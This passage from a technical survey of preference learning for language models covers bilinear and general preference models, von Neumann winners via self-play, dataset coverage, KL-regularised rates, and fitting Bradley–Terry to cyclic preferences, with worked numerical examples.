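Other symmetric links add a second-order term, also proportional to e². For the logistic link, X ≤ (η/8 + 1/4)e². Earlier proofs of fast rates relied on the explicit formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. This proof works for any strongly convex regulariser, with a different constant, and for any skew-symmetric estimate, however the learner obtained it.

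For a response with features φ, the length of Eφ is the largest error in its log-odds against any opposing feature vector of length 1. The quantity e shows that the learner needs accurate estimates only for responses that π̂ produces, and that these must be accurate against every possible opponent.

### Two algorithms and their regret

To ensure this accuracy, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space, meaning that the average squared component of the features along each direction is at least C. This assumption is much stronger than the benchmark's, which only required the data to cover the best policy. Lee and colleagues argue that developers can get varied responses by sampling from several models or at different temperatures.

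Greedy sampling, the simpler of their two algorithms, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and the other from the exploration policy, and ask an annotator to compare them.
2. Fit Θ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood over skew-symmetric matrices.
3. Make the equilibrium policy of the estimated game the new current policy.

This algorithm does not use the low rank. Its regret is at most the smaller of two bounds, one of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C and the other of order d²√(T/C) up to logarithms. In the first bound, one factor of d² log T comes from estimating about d² entries of Θ, and the other comes from summing, over all rounds, the learner's remaining uncertainty about each new comparison. The factor 1/C comes from converting accuracy against the exploration policy's typical responses into accuracy against every opponent.

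The other algorithm, explore-then-commit, draws both responses from the exploration policy for the first T₀ rounds. It then fits Θ with a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low rank, and plays the resulting equilibrium policy for the remaining rounds. Leaving out κ and logarithms, the squared error in Θ is of order r/(C⁴T₀), so the total regret is about T₀ for exploration plus ηrT/(C⁴T₀) for the rest. The two terms are equal when T₀ is √(ηrT)/C², and the regret is then of the same order. Without the regulariser, the same calculation gives regret of order r^(1/3)T^(2/3)/C^(4/3).

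Both algorithms assume that a computer can find the exact equilibrium of the estimated game, which for a language model is a game over all possible texts.

### How much the dimension still matters

Lee and colleagues describe the regret of explore-then-commit as free of polynomial factors of d, apart from those that enter through 1/C. This exception is large. A feature vector of length at most 1 has squared components that add up to at most 1 over d perpendicular directions, so C can't exceed 1/d. Even with the best possible coverage, the bounds are:

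| Algorithm | Using the regulariser | Without using it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | ηd⁵(log T)² | d^(5/2) √T |
| Explore-then-commit | d² √(ηrT) | r^(1/3) d^(4/3) T^(2/3) |

Explore-then-commit soon loses its advantage as coverage worsens, because its bounds depend more strongly on C. If η and r are both 1, its √T bound is better than greedy sampling's only when 1/C is between d and d^(4/3). With 100 features, this range is 100 to about 460.

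The guarantee also requires a large amount of data. The explore-then-commit theorem requires the total number of rounds T to be at least of order dr/C⁴, but the estimation result it relies on requires that many rounds of exploration. Even with the best coverage, the guarantee applies only after at least rd⁵ comparisons, which is more than 10^18 for the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B.

A linear Bradley–Terry reward is much cheaper to learn under the same coverage. A version of the argument above bounds its regularised shortfall by a multiple of η times the squared error in reward differences. If the feature differences cover every direction to degree C, the benchmark result bounds this squared error by order d/(Cm) after m comparisons. Ignoring constants, κ and logarithms, the comparisons needed for a loss of ε are:

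| Model and method | With the best coverage | 100 features, ε = 0.01, η = r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry reward | ηd²/ε | 1 million |
| Bilinear model, explore-then-commit | ηrd⁴/ε, and at least rd⁵ | 10 billion |
| Bilinear model, greedy sampling | ηd⁵/ε | 1 trillion |

The loss is in units of reward in the first row and win probability in the others. These units differ by only a constant factor when the two responses in each pair are about equally likely to win. The rank-2 model has about twice as many unknowns as the linear reward, but its guarantee requires 10,000 times as many comparisons. Both guarantees are upper bounds, and Lee and colleagues don't show that they are tight, so the real gap may be much smaller.

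A learner that has to predict every pair, though, cannot avoid some dependence on dimension beyond the number of unknowns. Suppose each response has exactly one of d features. A rank-2 matrix Θ can then make one feature beat another and leave every other pair tied. This is a version of the hidden-pair problem from ranking, so the learner may have to try most pairs of features even though the rank is as low as possible.

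Lee and colleagues use such matrices to show that the eluder dimension of the model is of order d², whatever the rank r. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which no result can be predicted from the earlier ones. Many regret analyses depend on it, so they can't benefit from low rank. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable models, which controls the error in many passive problems, is only of order dr.

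Coverage is the least realistic assumption for language models. As Zhu and colleagues observed in the benchmark setting, the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. The features then barely vary in some directions, so C is close to zero. A developer could first project the features onto the directions that vary, which would increase C and reduce d but would ignore any preferences that depend on the discarded directions.

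Lee and colleagues also show how to build an exploration policy when none is available, by repeatedly choosing the response whose features the earlier responses cover least. The procedure needs no annotator judgements, but it takes on the order of d²/C² prompts and guarantees coverage of only about C/d, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the analysis needs from the link

The quadratic bound requires the link F to be symmetric and to have bounded first and second derivatives. Symmetry means that swapping the two responses doesn't change the link's slope, so the argument that every policy ties with itself still holds. The bound doesn't require a minimum slope, because it takes the error in Θ as given.

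Estimating Θ does require a minimum slope for the link function, and Lee and colleagues assume the slope is at least κ for every pair of feature vectors and every matrix in the class. For greedy sampling, the (log T)² regret bound grows as 1/κ and the √T bound as 1/√κ. For explore-then-commit, the regret bound grows as 1/κ with the regulariser and as 1/κ^(2/3) without it. With the logistic link, 1/κ is about 150 if log-odds can reach 5. For the logistic link and others whose slope changes gradually enough, they show that explore-then-commit needs the minimum slope only under the true Θ.

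Only the proof for greedy sampling relies on the logistic form. It uses a confidence set, a region that contains the true Θ with high probability in every round, and the version that Lee and colleagues cite requires a likelihood that matches the link. For other links, they propose starting with a phase of random comparisons, whose length doesn't depend on T, and then using a quasi-likelihood estimator. Like the general loss in the benchmark, this estimator only needs the residuals to have mean zero. They say the dependence on d and T stays the same. Explore-then-commit works with any link that meets their conditions, including the linear one.

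The learner still needs to know the link F, because an equilibrium depends on the size of the win probabilities, while a Condorcet winner depends only on which response wins more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, replacing the logistic link with a linear one while keeping the log-odds matrix fixed raises the probability of C in the unregularised equilibrium from 71% to 85%. A learner who recovers Θ perfectly but uses the wrong link can therefore choose a policy that loses to B.

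## No structure at all: general preferences and the von Neumann winner

A learner who works with win probabilities directly doesn't need a link function. In the general preference model, each pair has its own probability, unconstrained by the others. Even so, a learner who can choose which pairs to compare can find a von Neumann winner, which beats or ties every item on average, without estimating every pair's probability.

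Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) trace the von Neumann winner to social choice theory in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) studied it there as the "maximal lottery". Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in their work on contextual dueling bandits, where a learner sees a context such as a search query, picks two options and observes which one wins. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) credit Munos and colleagues with the first formal treatment of non-transitive preferences in that setting in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

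### Why a winner always exists

In the preference game from the first section, let V(w,u) be the probability that the first player wins by drawing an item from distribution w when the second player draws from u. By symmetry, V(w,w) = 1/2. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The second player can always copy the first, so the first player cannot guarantee more than 1/2. In symbols, max_w min_u V(w,u) ≤ 1/2.
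2. The first player can also copy the second, so min_u max_w V(w,u) ≥ 1/2.
3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that these two quantities are equal, so both are exactly 1/2.

The w that attains the maximum in the first step wins at least half the time against every u, so it is a von Neumann winner.

Unlike a Borda score, this guarantee doesn't depend on how many copies of an item are on the list. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Brandl and colleagues that no other solution concept satisfies two consistency conditions from social choice theory. Roughly, the first requires that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too, and the second concerns copies of an item.

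The winning distribution can be very sensitive to the preference probabilities. If A beats B with probability 0.501, it puts all its probability on A, and if A beats B with probability 0.499, it puts all its probability on B. Telling these cases apart takes hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but there is little reason to, because either item wins at least 49.9% of the time against the other. The usual goal is therefore an ε-approximate winner, a distribution that wins with probability at least 1/2 − ε against every item.

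### Two learners playing each other

Dudík and colleagues find an approximate winner by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, an approach they credit to Ailon and colleagues (2014). In outline, each round works as follows:

1. Each learner draws an item at random, favouring items that have done well so far.
2. An annotator compares the two items.
3. Each learner updates its record for the item it drew, giving the result more weight if it rarely draws that item.

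The extra weight in the third step makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not draw the item and so learned nothing about it.

Bandit algorithms of this kind bound the learner's regret. After T rounds, the learner has won at most R fewer times than the best single item would have won against the same opponents, where R is of order √(nT log n). The bound holds however the opponents are chosen, which is essential here because the opponent is also learning.

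Let w̄ and ū be the two learners' average distributions over the T rounds, and let A be the first learner's average probability of winning. The second learner wins with average probability 1 − A. By its regret guarantee, no fixed item j would have done better than this by more than R/T, so

V(w̄, j) ≥ A − R/T for every item j.

The first learner's guarantee gives A ≥ V(i, ū) − R/T for every item i. Averaging this over items drawn from ū gives A ≥ V(ū, ū) − R/T, which is 1/2 − R/T. Combining the two results,

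V(w̄, j) ≥ 1/2 − 2R/T for every item j.

The first learner's average play is therefore an ε-approximate winner once 2R/T falls to ε, which takes on the order of n log n/ε² comparisons. The argument never uses the minimax theorem, so letting T grow without limit gives a second proof that a winner exists. The result also agrees with the bound of Dudík and colleagues in the case without contexts. (Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, so their ε is twice the shortfall in win probability.)

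For 1,000 items and ε = 0.05, n/ε² is 400,000 comparisons. Estimating all 499,500 pairs separately to the same accuracy takes 1/ε² = 400 comparisons each, or about 200 million. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which matter a lot at this size. With the constant of 12 in the regret bound that Dudík and colleagues use, and a 5% chance of failure, self-play needs about 600 million comparisons. Estimating every pair at once, with the same chance of failure, needs about 1.7 billion under a standard bound. The guaranteed saving is then only about threefold, though it grows almost in proportion to n.

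Self-play reduces the number of comparisons because a learner needs only each item's average result against the opponent's current mixture, which is n numbers, instead of a result for every pair of items, which is n(n − 1)/2. Ranking by Borda score needs few comparisons for the same reason, but its opponents are chosen uniformly at random, while in self-play the opponent's mixture shifts towards items that beat the learner.

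### What the average play leaves out

Finding an approximate von Neumann winner without any assumptions has a sample complexity of n/ε², which matches, up to a logarithmic factor, that of finding an approximately best item under strong transitivity. Dropping every assumption therefore seems to require almost no extra comparisons, even though finding a best item under weak transitivity takes on the order of n². The rates differ because an approximate von Neumann winner can be a mixture of items instead of a single one.

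In the earlier example, each item always beats the one directly below it, and every other pair is nearly even. Drawing uniformly from all 1,000 items wins at least about 49.95% of the time against any opponent, because only one item loses badly to that opponent. The learner can therefore reach ε = 0.05 without making any comparisons.

For the same reason, an approximate winner may not identify the best item even if one exists. If one item beats each of the others with probability 0.52 and all the others tie, then every distribution is within 0.02 of a von Neumann winner. At ε = 0.05, the learner could return any item. Self-play doesn't provide a ranking either. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so every other item gets zero, whether it is second best or last. The learners also gather little data about the other items, since they mostly stop drawing them.

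### Adding prompts and policies

With prompts, the items become policies, and a policy class may contain billions of them. Applying the n/ε² result with one item per policy would be hopeless. Dudík and colleagues instead use the fact that a comparison of two responses is informative about every policy that would have chosen either of them. With K possible responses per prompt and a class of N policies, self-play finds a mixture of policies that is within ε of beating or tying every policy in the class after on the order of

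K log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons. Ignoring constants and δ, ten responses, a billion policies and ε = 0.05 give about 83,000. Their regret bound even holds if an adversary picks the prompts and changes the preference matrix from round to round.

This algorithm is computationally difficult because it stores and updates a weight for each of the billion policies. Dudík and colleagues also give two methods that avoid this by repeatedly calling an ordinary classification algorithm. Both compare pairs of responses chosen uniformly at random, so annotators can make all the comparisons in advance. The number of comparisons then grows as K² instead of K, because only one comparison in K² tests any particular ordered pair. In the same example, that is about 830,000 comparisons, which is manageable. But the bounds on calls to the classification algorithm grow as 1/ε⁴ and at least as K⁶, which gives over 10¹²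 calls.

Neither approach works directly for language models, because their possible responses are practically unlimited. The learner has to assume something about how preferences for one pair of responses relate to preferences for another.

### A class of preference functions in place of the link

The weakest common assumption is realisability, which means that the true preference function belongs to a known class of N candidates. Each candidate gives a preference probability for any prompt and pair of responses. Given m recorded comparisons, the learner picks the candidate with the highest likelihood.

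A candidate with mean squared error e has a higher likelihood than the true function with probability at most about exp(−cme), for some constant c. A union bound over the N candidates then shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the selected one has a mean squared error of order log(N/δ)/m on pairs like those in the data. The bound doesn't involve a link function or a curvature constant κ, because the candidates predict probabilities directly.

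Realisability is still a structural assumption, and its strength depends on N, the size of the function class. For 1,000 items, the log N needed to approximate every Bradley–Terry model is roughly proportional to the 999 free scores, while for all preference matrices it is roughly proportional to the 499,500 free probabilities. A neural network lies in between, but nobody can verify that it can represent the true preferences. The learner can therefore do without structure for a fixed list of items, but for text the choice of function class replaces the link function as the structural assumption.

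Wang and colleagues show why the link is unnecessary when the target is a von Neumann winner. For reinforcement learning from trajectory comparisons, they prove that if preferences come from rewards through an unknown link, the comparisons may not determine which of two policies has the higher average reward. The safe and risky policies discussed earlier are an example. If the target is a von Neumann winner, the safe policy is better because it wins more often.

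Their bounds show the same difference. For preferences based on rewards, they describe an interface that asks annotators about a trajectory only when the plausible reward functions disagree about it. In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, where annotators judge single steps, it needs on the order of

H²S²A²/(κ²ε²)

comparisons, up to logarithms. For general preferences that depend only on how a trajectory ends, they use self-play. If each learner's regret over T episodes is at most b√T, then 16b²/ε² episodes are enough, with one comparison per episode and no κ. (Here ε bounds the sum of the two players' shortfalls.) The value of b depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the environment. For preferences over entire trajectories, they adapt an optimistic maximum-likelihood method, which requires that a learner can't keep encountering comparisons that earlier ones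 don't help to predict.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues studied language-model policies with a realisable preference class and a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work implies regret of order √T when annotators judge new responses during training, and a sample complexity of order 1/ε² for a fixed dataset. These are the usual rates without a penalty, so the KL term did not improve the rates in this analysis.

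### What a fixed dataset must contain

With a scalar reward, a dataset that covers the best policy is enough, as in the benchmark. Without a scalar reward, the learner also has to know how that policy performs against its opponents. The following example shows how covering the best policy alone can fail.

Annotators have compared response A with response D many times, and B with D many times, but never A with B. Both A and B beat D 80% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry this settles the matter, because equal records against D imply equal scores, so A and B tie. Under general preferences, the data are equally consistent with two very different tables:

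| | A beats B | A beats D | B beats D | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | A |
| Second table | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | B |

The dataset covers the winner thoroughly in both tables, but every policy still loses at least 70% of the time to some opponent in one of them. Suppose the learner answers A, B and D with probabilities a, b and d. Its win probability is 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2d against A in the first table and 0.1a + 0.5b + 0.2d against B in the second. The average is 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.2d, which is at most 0.3, so at least one of the two is as well. More comparisons with D cannot change this. Pessimism doesn't help either, because A and B both appear often in the data and only their comparison with each other is missing.

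The usual requirement is unilateral coverage, meaning the data cover the winner's responses paired with every possible opposing response. Cui and Du (2022) showed that offline two-player zero-sum games require this coverage in general, according to *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026).

Unilateral coverage requires much less than comparing every pair. If the winner is a single item, a star design that compares it with each of the others is enough. This design may not reveal the order of the other items, but finding a von Neumann winner doesn't require that order. The learner can stop once the central item has won at least half its matches against each opponent, up to sampling error. In practice, though, whoever collects the data has to choose the central item before knowing which item wins. If the winner is a mixture, the data must cover the matches of every item in it.

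### Faster rates with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes both coverage and estimation easier. With η as in the previous section (a larger value means a weaker penalty), the equilibrium policy has the form

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that response y beats a response drawn from π*. Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and e^η, and so does the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The equilibrium can therefore make a response at most e^η times more or less likely than it is under the reference model.

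Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove fast rates for greedy sampling, which plays the equilibrium of the estimated game without any bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Online, the reference model serves as the exploration policy. The regret is at most of order

e^η D log(NT/δ),

where D is the eluder dimension of the preference class. The average loss thus falls almost as 1/T, whereas earlier bounds for general preferences gave 1/√T.

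For a fixed dataset, their bound on the number of comparisons is

8η(e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) C log(N/δ)/ε.

Wu and colleagues describe this as needing only single-policy coverage, which is consistent with the example with A, B and D because the policy that the data must cover is the reference model, not the winner. C measures how well the dataset covers pairs in which both responses come from the reference model, and it equals 1 if annotators judged exactly such pairs. In the example, a reference model that sometimes answers A and sometimes B would produce direct comparisons between them. Any equilibrium can move only so far from the reference model, so this coverage extends to every policy that matters. Each time the proof substitutes the reference model for another policy, it can lose another factor of e^η, and these factors multiply to e^(8η).

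*Beyond Pessimism* avoids the exponential factors by using the shape of the equilibrium more directly. Zhang, Chen and Jiang estimate the payoffs by least squares and also play the equilibrium of the estimated game. Their proof has three parts:

1. Against a fixed opponent, a policy's shortfall from the best reply is exactly the KL divergence between the two, divided by η.
2. If two policies have the exponential form above, their KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. The exponents are η times the expected payoffs, so an error of e in the payoffs leads to a shortfall of at most ηe²/2.
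3. The estimated equilibrium is within a distance of 2ηE of the true one, where E is the largest error in any response's estimated payoff against the true equilibrium policy. Errors elsewhere in the payoff table cancel because the table is skew-symmetric.

Together these bound the loss by a multiple of (η + η³)E². The analysis by Lee and colleagues, which covers other regularisers, also gives a squared error, but measured on the responses of the learned policy. That works when the learner can keep collecting data. A fixed dataset may not cover a policy that nobody knew in advance, so measuring the error at the true equilibrium is more useful here. Under unilateral coverage, the number of comparisons is of order

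(η + η³) C_uni log(N/δ)/ε,

where C_uni is the factor by which errors can grow between the pairs in the data and the pairs that unilateral coverage requires.

To see what these constants mean, suppose that the reference model gives two responses equal probability and annotators always prefer the first. The table shows how often the equilibrium policy chooses the first response, and the factors that multiply coverage and log(N/δ)/ε in each bound:

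| η | Probability of the preferred response | Wu and colleagues, general preferences | Wu and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | *Beyond Pessimism*, constant omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 95,000 | 120 | 2 |
| 5 | 92% | 9 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 million | 130 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 2 × 10³⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1,010 |

With η = 1, the policy still gives the worse response 38% of the time, even though annotators never prefer it. At values of η that would make that response rare, Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences requires more comparisons than anyone could collect. Their simulations don't test how the number of comparisons needed depends on η, because they use only η = 1, with six fixed responses. In those simulations, the regret of greedy sampling grew at about the same rate as that of methods that explore deliberately, and ended slightly higher.

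The last column is not directly comparable with the others, because C_uni can be far larger than C. C_uni requires accuracy against every opposing response, including those that the reference model almost never produces. If the data come from the reference model and the preference class has no structure, C_uni is at least 1/(2p), where p is the probability of the rarest response. This bound is enormous for long texts, so a developer needs either a preference class that extrapolates well to rare responses or a small η.

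A rate of 1/ε improves on 1/ε² only when ε is small enough. If we ignore the other constants, (η + η³)/ε is smaller than 1/ε² when ε is below 1/(η + η³), which is about 0.001 at η = 10.

These rates don't make the original von Neumann winner easier to find. With a uniform reference policy over n items, the regularised equilibrium's win rate against some opponent may fall below one half by up to (log n)/η. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05 with 1,000 items, η must be about 138. At ε = 0.05, η³/ε is then about 53 million, while 1/ε² is 400. The fast rates are useful when the developer wants to stay close to the reference model anyway.

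Three papers from May 2026 extend work on the offline problem. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) considers games with several steps, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) considers games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) change the objective so that players consider how much a policy's win rate varies across opponents as well as its average. An average win rate of 50% can mean that a policy ties with every opponent, or that it always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. The paper reports an offline error of order 1/m after m comparisons, with constants that grow with the players' aversion to risk.

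### Updates are not comparisons

Many papers on Nash learning report how many updates an algorithm needs to reach equilibrium. This measures computation, and readers can infer little from it about how many comparisons annotators have to make.

The self-play argument shows why the number of updates matters. It guarantees only that the learners' average play is good. When preferences form a cycle, the current policies can keep cycling even as their averages converge. Zhou and colleagues point out that playing the average of all past policies is impractical when each policy is a large language model, so they want the final policy itself to be close to equilibrium.

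Their extragradient method achieves this by first making a trial update based on how each response does against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update based on how each response does against the trial policy. With a KL penalty, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. If the factor is 0.9, about 44 updates reduce the distance a hundredfold. For the original game, which has no penalty, the method needs on the order of 1/ε updates, compared with 1/ε² for online mirror descent, a standard alternative.

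These counts apply when the algorithm knows exactly how often each response beats the current policy. Zhou and colleagues show that if it has to estimate these win rates, the final policy keeps an error proportional to the variance of the estimates. Collecting more comparisons for each update reduces this error, but running more updates does not.

Zhang, Chen and Jiang separate the two costs in a single bound. They replace the exact equilibrium with T rounds of self-play on payoffs estimated from m comparisons, and the final policies then have a loss of order

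η/√T + (η + η³) C_uni log(N/δ)/m.

The first term depends only on computation, so a developer can halve it by running four times as many updates on the same dataset. The second term doesn't change with more training, and halving it takes twice as many comparisons.

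## Fitting Bradley–Terry to preferences it does not describe

Bradley–Terry remains the most common reward model, whether or not one score per response can explain the annotators' choices. With enough comparisons, the fitted scores converge even when the true preferences form cycles. Their limits depend on both the preference matrix and how often annotators compared each pair.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

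Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the usual training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average, over the compared pairs, of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Here p is the true probability that the first response wins, and q is the model's prediction. This is the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The average weights each pair by its share of the data, so with unlimited data the fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences on the pairs that annotators compared. If the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, this model matches them exactly, but otherwise some error remains even with unlimited data.

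For a fixed list of items, the fitted scores satisfy one condition for each item i:

Σ w(i,j) [σ(s(i) − s(j)) − P(i,j)] = 0,

where the sum runs over the other items j, and w(i,j) is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. In words, each item's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. The condition used earlier for the 0.7 cycle is the case where all the shares are equal. A change in the preferences that leaves every win total the same therefore leaves the fit the same too. If annotators compare A, B and C equally often, raising P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) by the same amount is a change of this kind.

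Pukdee and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons of 16 responses. They started from Bradley–Terry preferences and added cycles of three responses that left all the win totals unchanged. They then trained a small neural network on each version:

| Comparisons | Score error, Bradley–Terry data | Score error, cyclic data | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, cyclic data |
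|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target in both versions, but the predicted probabilities stayed much further from the truth when the data contained cycles.

Learning the closest model takes about as many comparisons as learning a true one. The benchmark proof relied on every residual, the gap between an outcome and its predicted probability, having mean zero. When the model is false, the residuals no longer all have mean zero, but at the closest model their contributions to the gradient still average to zero over randomly drawn pairs. The rest of the proof still holds, so after m comparisons a linear fit with d features is within order (1/κ)√(d/m) of the closest model. The fit's standard errors shrink as usual, but they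 measure distance to the closest model rather than to the truth.

A false model can still be the better choice when data are scarce. Suppose there are 100 items whose comparisons are all fairly close to even, and the closest Bradley–Terry model is typically off by 0.1 in each probability. More data won't remove that error. Estimating every pair separately avoids it, but there are far more numbers to learn. By the large-sample formulas, Bradley–Terry gives more accurate probabilities until there are about 120,000 comparisons, or 25 per pair. If the closest model is typically off by only 0.03, that threshold rises to about 1.3 million.

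### How the choice of pairs can decide the ranking

In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, equal sampling gives three equal scores. Now let annotators compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs. C wins 70% of its comparisons with A and loses 70% of the same number with B, so its score must lie exactly halfway between theirs. If g is the gap between A and B, the condition for A becomes

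10σ(g) + σ(g/2) = 10 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 7.3.

The solution is g = 0.71, which puts A 0.71 above B and 0.36 above C. The ranking is therefore A, C, B.

| | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| B beats C | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| C beats A | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Any ranking of these responses contradicts at least one of the three preferences, but this one contradicts two. Fitting the common pair well makes the model less accurate on the two rare pairs. A developer who picks the response with the highest score gets A, which loses to C 70% of the time.

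By symmetry, oversampling B–C gives the ranking B, A, C, and oversampling C–A gives C, B, A. Comparing A with B only 10% more often than the other pairs is enough to put A on top, though only about 0.025 above C and 0.05 above B.

Such an imbalance can arise without anyone planning it. If a language model produces A and B ten times as often as C, and annotators compare random pairs of its responses, they will compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C. A different model, or the same model after more training, can produce the responses in different proportions and so lead to a different ranking, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

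More data makes the fit more likely to return the ranking that the sampling produced. With 120 comparisons in the ten-to-one proportions, the fit returns A, C, B a little under 60% of the time. With 1,200, it does so about 99% of the time. Testing on held-out comparisons does little to reveal the problem, because they usually have the same imbalance. The fit correctly predicts the winner in 63% of new comparisons sampled the same way, and no method could exceed 70%.

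The von Neumann winner does not have this problem because its definition uses the entries of the preference matrix directly. Sampling one pair more often only makes the estimate of that pair's entry more precise. For this cycle, it remains the uniform mixture of A, B and C if annotators compare every pair often enough.

### Datasets that satisfy the model by construction

Whether Bradley–Terry fits a dataset also depends on how the developer builds it. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The odds that i is the chosen response and j the rejected one, instead of the reverse, are then

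p₊(i)p₋(j) / [p₊(j)p₋(i)].

This splits into one factor for i and one for j, as Bradley–Terry requires, and the score of a response is log(p₊/p₋). Conversely, any Bradley–Terry preferences can come from a dataset of this form.

A developer can enforce the condition by taking every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a weaker one. The fitted score then measures how much more likely the stronger model is than the weaker one to write a given response. It predicts human preferences only to the extent that people prefer what the stronger model tends to write.

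Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may not fit datasets in which someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses then depend on each other. They note that standard tests of conditional independence could detect this dependence in simple settings but may be difficult to apply to high-dimensional preference data.

### Margins and connectivity

The theorems in the second half of their paper concern how quickly the fitted model learns. They assume that the data follow Bradley–Terry with scores no larger than B in absolute value. One version allows the true score function to lie outside the class being fitted, but none covers cyclic preferences. The theorems therefore don't show how far the fitted model is from the true preferences when Bradley–Terry is false.

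A fitted model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in their score gap is smaller than the gap itself, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. If 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the mean squared error in the gaps is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs have an error of 0.5 or more. The model therefore orders at least 90% − 4% = 86% of pairs correctly.

The error in the gaps depends on the connectivity of the comparisons. Any two score functions in the class being fitted disagree by some amount about the gaps in the training pairs and by some amount over the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first amount to the second. When it is low, two score functions can agree almost perfectly on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses.

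For 100 items, connectivity is about 2 if annotators compare all pairs equally often, 1 for the star design and 0.001 for the path. In the linear model with suitably centred features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the spread of the training pairs with the spread of the test responses, so it plays the same role as the coverage factor in the benchmark.

With λ for connectivity and κ for the curvature constant, the mean squared error in the gaps after m comparisons is at most of order

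(1/(λκ)) × [R + log(1 + e^(2B)) √(log(2/δ)/m)],

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its score functions can fit random labels and typically falls as 1/√m. Halving the typical error then takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times in the benchmark. In exchange, the bound covers neural networks as well as linear rewards.

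The bound can be very pessimistic because λ describes the worst case. The guarantee is 2,000 times weaker for the path than for the complete design, but in the benchmark's large-sample calculation the path required only 33 times as many comparisons. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the rejected response was strong or weak, and connectivity ranged from about 4 to 0.006. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when connectivity was high.

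Margins and connectivity can also conflict. Multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the margins, but in these simulations it lowered connectivity. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already wide.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts:

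| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity of the first two datasets to their emphasis on safety, since UltraFeedback covers general instructions. This is plausible, but four datasets are weak evidence, and PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity without having the lowest accuracy. The connectivity values are also puzzling, because connectivity is by definition 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test prompts is 0.0009. Sampling error in thousands of dimensions may explain this, in which case the values are only rough guides.

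The experiment also provides little evidence about misspecified models, because another reward model supplied the test labels. If that model gives each response a single score, its labels can't contain cycles.

### Pooled annotators

Even if every annotator follows Bradley–Terry, their combined answers generally do not. Suppose half of the annotators give A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent and answer at random. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.69 each. Under Bradley–Terry, A would then beat C with probability 0.83, but the pooled probability is 0.74. The closest Bradley–Terry model scores A 1.26 above C, while the annotators' own gaps average 2.

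*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as one example of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Another example is the instruction given to annotators. HH-RLHF combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has to give each response one score.

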